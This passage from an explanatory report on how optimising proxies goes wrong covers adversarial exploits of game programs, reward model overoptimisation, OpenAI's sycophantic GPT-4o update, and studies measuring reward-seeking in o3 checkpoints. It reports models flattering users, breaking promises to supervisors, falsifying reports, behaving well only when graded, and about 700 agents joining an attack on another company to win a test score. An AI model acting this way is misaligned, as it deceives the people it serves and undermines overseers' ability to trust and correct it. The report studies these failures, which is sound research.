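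*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) also points to a gap between strength and robustness, this time in programs for a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an attacker trained to exploit it. The researchers trained only one attacker per defence, so part of that difference could be chance.

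*When Actions Disappear* (2026) examined simplified poker and other small games, with an attacker that could remove some of a program's legal moves. Programs trained by self-play did much worse when the attacker chose which moves to remove than when moves disappeared at random, and further training did not restore their performance. This attacker had a power no Go player has, so the results are better evidence of how much these programs depend on a few important decisions than of what an ordinary opponent could do.

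### What an attacker would need elsewhere

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the programs are far better than people and an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves. But a Go opponent can steer the situation for 200 moves or more, which a patient on a transplant list cannot do. The experiments show that a system with excellent average performance can still have a fatal weakness, but not how likely such a weakness is in any other system.

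The Go attacker also had far more access than most attackers would. It could run KataGo's network on any position and play about a million games against an opponent that didn't change, with no penalty for losing. A job applicant whose pymetrics results stay on file for 330 days has no comparable access. Medicare Advantage insurers come closer, since they know what each diagnosis is worth and submit records for millions of members every year.

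However, finding a weakness usually takes much more access than using it. Pelrine needed only the attacker's game records, and later players needed only to hear how the strategy worked.

A company that runs its system on its own servers can limit how often outsiders test it, watch for repeated patterns and change the system while an attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind for Go. These defences can't protect a version of KataGo that people have already downloaded, because an attacker can practise against that copy for as long as it takes.

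## Language models trained on approval and scores

KataGo's training could reward exactly what its programmer wanted, but no rule defines a useful and honest answer to a question. Companies that build chatbots therefore train them on substitutes, such as whether people liked an answer or whether it passed a test.

A *language model* is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a large collection of writing and then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers to a request and receives a score, called a *reward*, for each. The training program then adjusts the network so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

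Some rewards come directly from people, who rate an answer or pick the better of two. People can't read every answer that training requires, so developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Other rewards come from automatic graders, such as tests that code must pass.

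Human ratings, reward model scores and test results are all proxies for usefulness and honesty. A rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and a reward model trained on that rater's choices will copy the preference and add errors of its own. Code can pass every test because it contains the expected outputs instead of a method for calculating them.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

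*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a reward model can be trusted. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large, fixed "gold" reward model instead and defined its score as the true score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements of about 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

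The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, the pattern that the theorems on proxies warn of. The researchers measured how far the language model's behaviour had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. They tried two methods of optimisation. In the simpler one, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed

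R(d) = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the early steps gain, and β reflects how quickly further steps erode that gain. Both depend on the proxy model and the method.

For the simpler method, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a true score of 0.83. The true score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.81 with 10,000 and 0.38 with a million. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

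Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were more reliable under optimisation. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point raised the proxy score it could reach at a given distance, but not the gold score. In these experiments, the penalty had little benefit beyond that of stopping training early.

The gold model made the experiment possible, but it captured only one kind of failure, in which the proxies predicted the gold model's judgements badly. When people do the judging, even a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly can reward answers that are bad for them.

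### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

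OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and a rating records only how someone felt at that moment. A user who is told that their plan to resign is brilliant may press thumbs-up and later regret resigning. In its first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

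The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's total is 8 − 3w and the flattering one's is 6 + 3w, so the honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. If w starts at 0.25 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.05, the honest answer still leads by 7.1 to 6.9 after either change alone. After both, the flattering answer leads by 7.05 to 6.95, and training then makes flattery more common.

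### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

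Although testers were uneasy about the update, the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on all three. An auditor who checked the Optum health score against spending would have made the same mistake. The trial also resembled the first step of a staged release, which catches only the faults people are looking for.

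OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophancy and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the trial results look good. This gives the company a check that doesn't depend on users' approval. But testers' impressions are harder to compare between launches, and a company under pressure to release a product can easily explain them away.

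### What flattery does to users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with people who had answered the same kinds of requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception or harm to others.

In the experiments, some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering model, and others with a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

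That last result is a problem for training on approval, because the people affected gave higher ratings to the model that had served them worse. Asking more users for ratings would measure this preference more precisely without correcting it. The experiments measured intentions after brief contact, so they don't show how many friendships or marriages such advice has damaged. Asking people weeks later how the advice turned out might give a better signal. OpenAI said after the update that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but that is also a proxy and is slow to collect.

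### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to flatter without any representation of how its trainers score it. Researchers distinguish this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. Meinke (2026) also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A model that considers faking a test result and refrains only because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

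Good behaviour therefore can't reveal whether a model is reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models had learned about their grader. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, proceeded in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
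2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, other party prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other party. The two parties' preferences must conflict. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might adopt that style because it inferred that users would like it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the task, because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

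They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

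The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

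The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was trained on any of the documents, so the 87% figure does not show that they caused its dishonesty. The large change came in the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. That honesty could disappear if the model concluded that nobody was grading it. A second evaluation, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

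The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. It mostly identified the party each model had been trained to please, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. Another organisation, Redwood Research, supplied two models trained to cheat on tests. For one coding style, training to cheat raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in the first model, but only from 2 to 15 in the second.

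The main results describe unfinished versions of o3, not the released product. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

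### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

More varied training may increase reward-seeking, even though it was an obvious remedy for Go programs, which were vulnerable partly because their practice games were too alike. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

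The mechanism is easiest to see with a simpler formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which borrows ideas from population genetics to predict how a model's behaviour will change. Each batch of training strengthens a behaviour by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is how far above average those answers score, and κη is a constant of the training method. A behaviour spreads faster if it is already common or if the answers that show it score further above average.

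Suppose a model can score well on a task in two ways. It can use a habit that works only on that kind of task, which appears in 10% of answers, or it can work out what the grader wants, which works on every kind of task but appears in only 1% of answers. Both have the same advantage. If all 100 batches of training use one kind of task, the specific habit receives ten times as much reinforcement as working out what the grader wants. If each batch uses a different kind of task, each specific habit is reinforced in only one batch, while working out what the grader wants is reinforced in all 100 and receives ten times as much reinforcement as any single habit.

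In this example, the general strategy pulls ahead once there are more than 10 kinds of task. If it appeared in only 0.1% of answers at first, it would need more than 100 kinds. *Physics of RL* presents a separate toy model with a similar result, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still come to dominate if training is varied enough.

My example's arithmetic depends on the strategy carrying over fully from one kind of task to another.

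If a model learns to consider the grader only in coding tasks, variety in other tasks adds nothing. The comparison also assumes that both strategies earn equal rewards, but training can favour a habit specific to one task if that habit solves the task better.

Developers usually deal with a bad proxy by adding training tasks in which the proxy and the true objective differ. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward also earns full marks on the new tasks. Better graders would reduce the harm while the model is being graded, but they would not determine what it does when it concludes that no grader is present.

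### One update for everyone, and one reversal

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company watched early use and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

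Few of the other systems in this report were repaired so fast. British patients with liver cancer waited nearly three years for a corrected score after the transplant agency agreed to review their access. OpenAI had an easier task because it still had an earlier version that worked acceptably and could restore it without anyone's agreement. It also ran the model centrally, so one reversal reached every user.

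The reversal could not undo earlier conversations. If one user in 100,000 acted on bad advice during those few days, that would be up to 5,000 people. Central control also let the company decide for all users at once that their approval outweighed its testers' doubts.

More variety among chatbots might not have protected people. All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested tended to flatter, which is consistent with different companies making correlated errors because they train on similar kinds of approval. OpenAI acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference" and planned to let users choose among several personalities. That would suit people who want a blunter assistant, but those most susceptible to flattery might choose the most flattering option.

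Reward-seeking would be harder to reverse than the GPT-4o update. Users noticed the flattery within days, but a reward-seeking model may behave well whenever someone is checking, and every recent version may share the tendency. Reward-seeking could matter most when many copies of a model work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running one internal OpenAI model, cooperated in pursuit of a test score. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, most often to learn how the test was scored.

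A central developer has one advantage in looking for such tendencies, because it can compare the versions saved throughout training before releasing any. The o3 study was possible only because OpenAI took part. Outside researchers can make this comparison on their own only if the developer publishes those versions, as Olmo's did.
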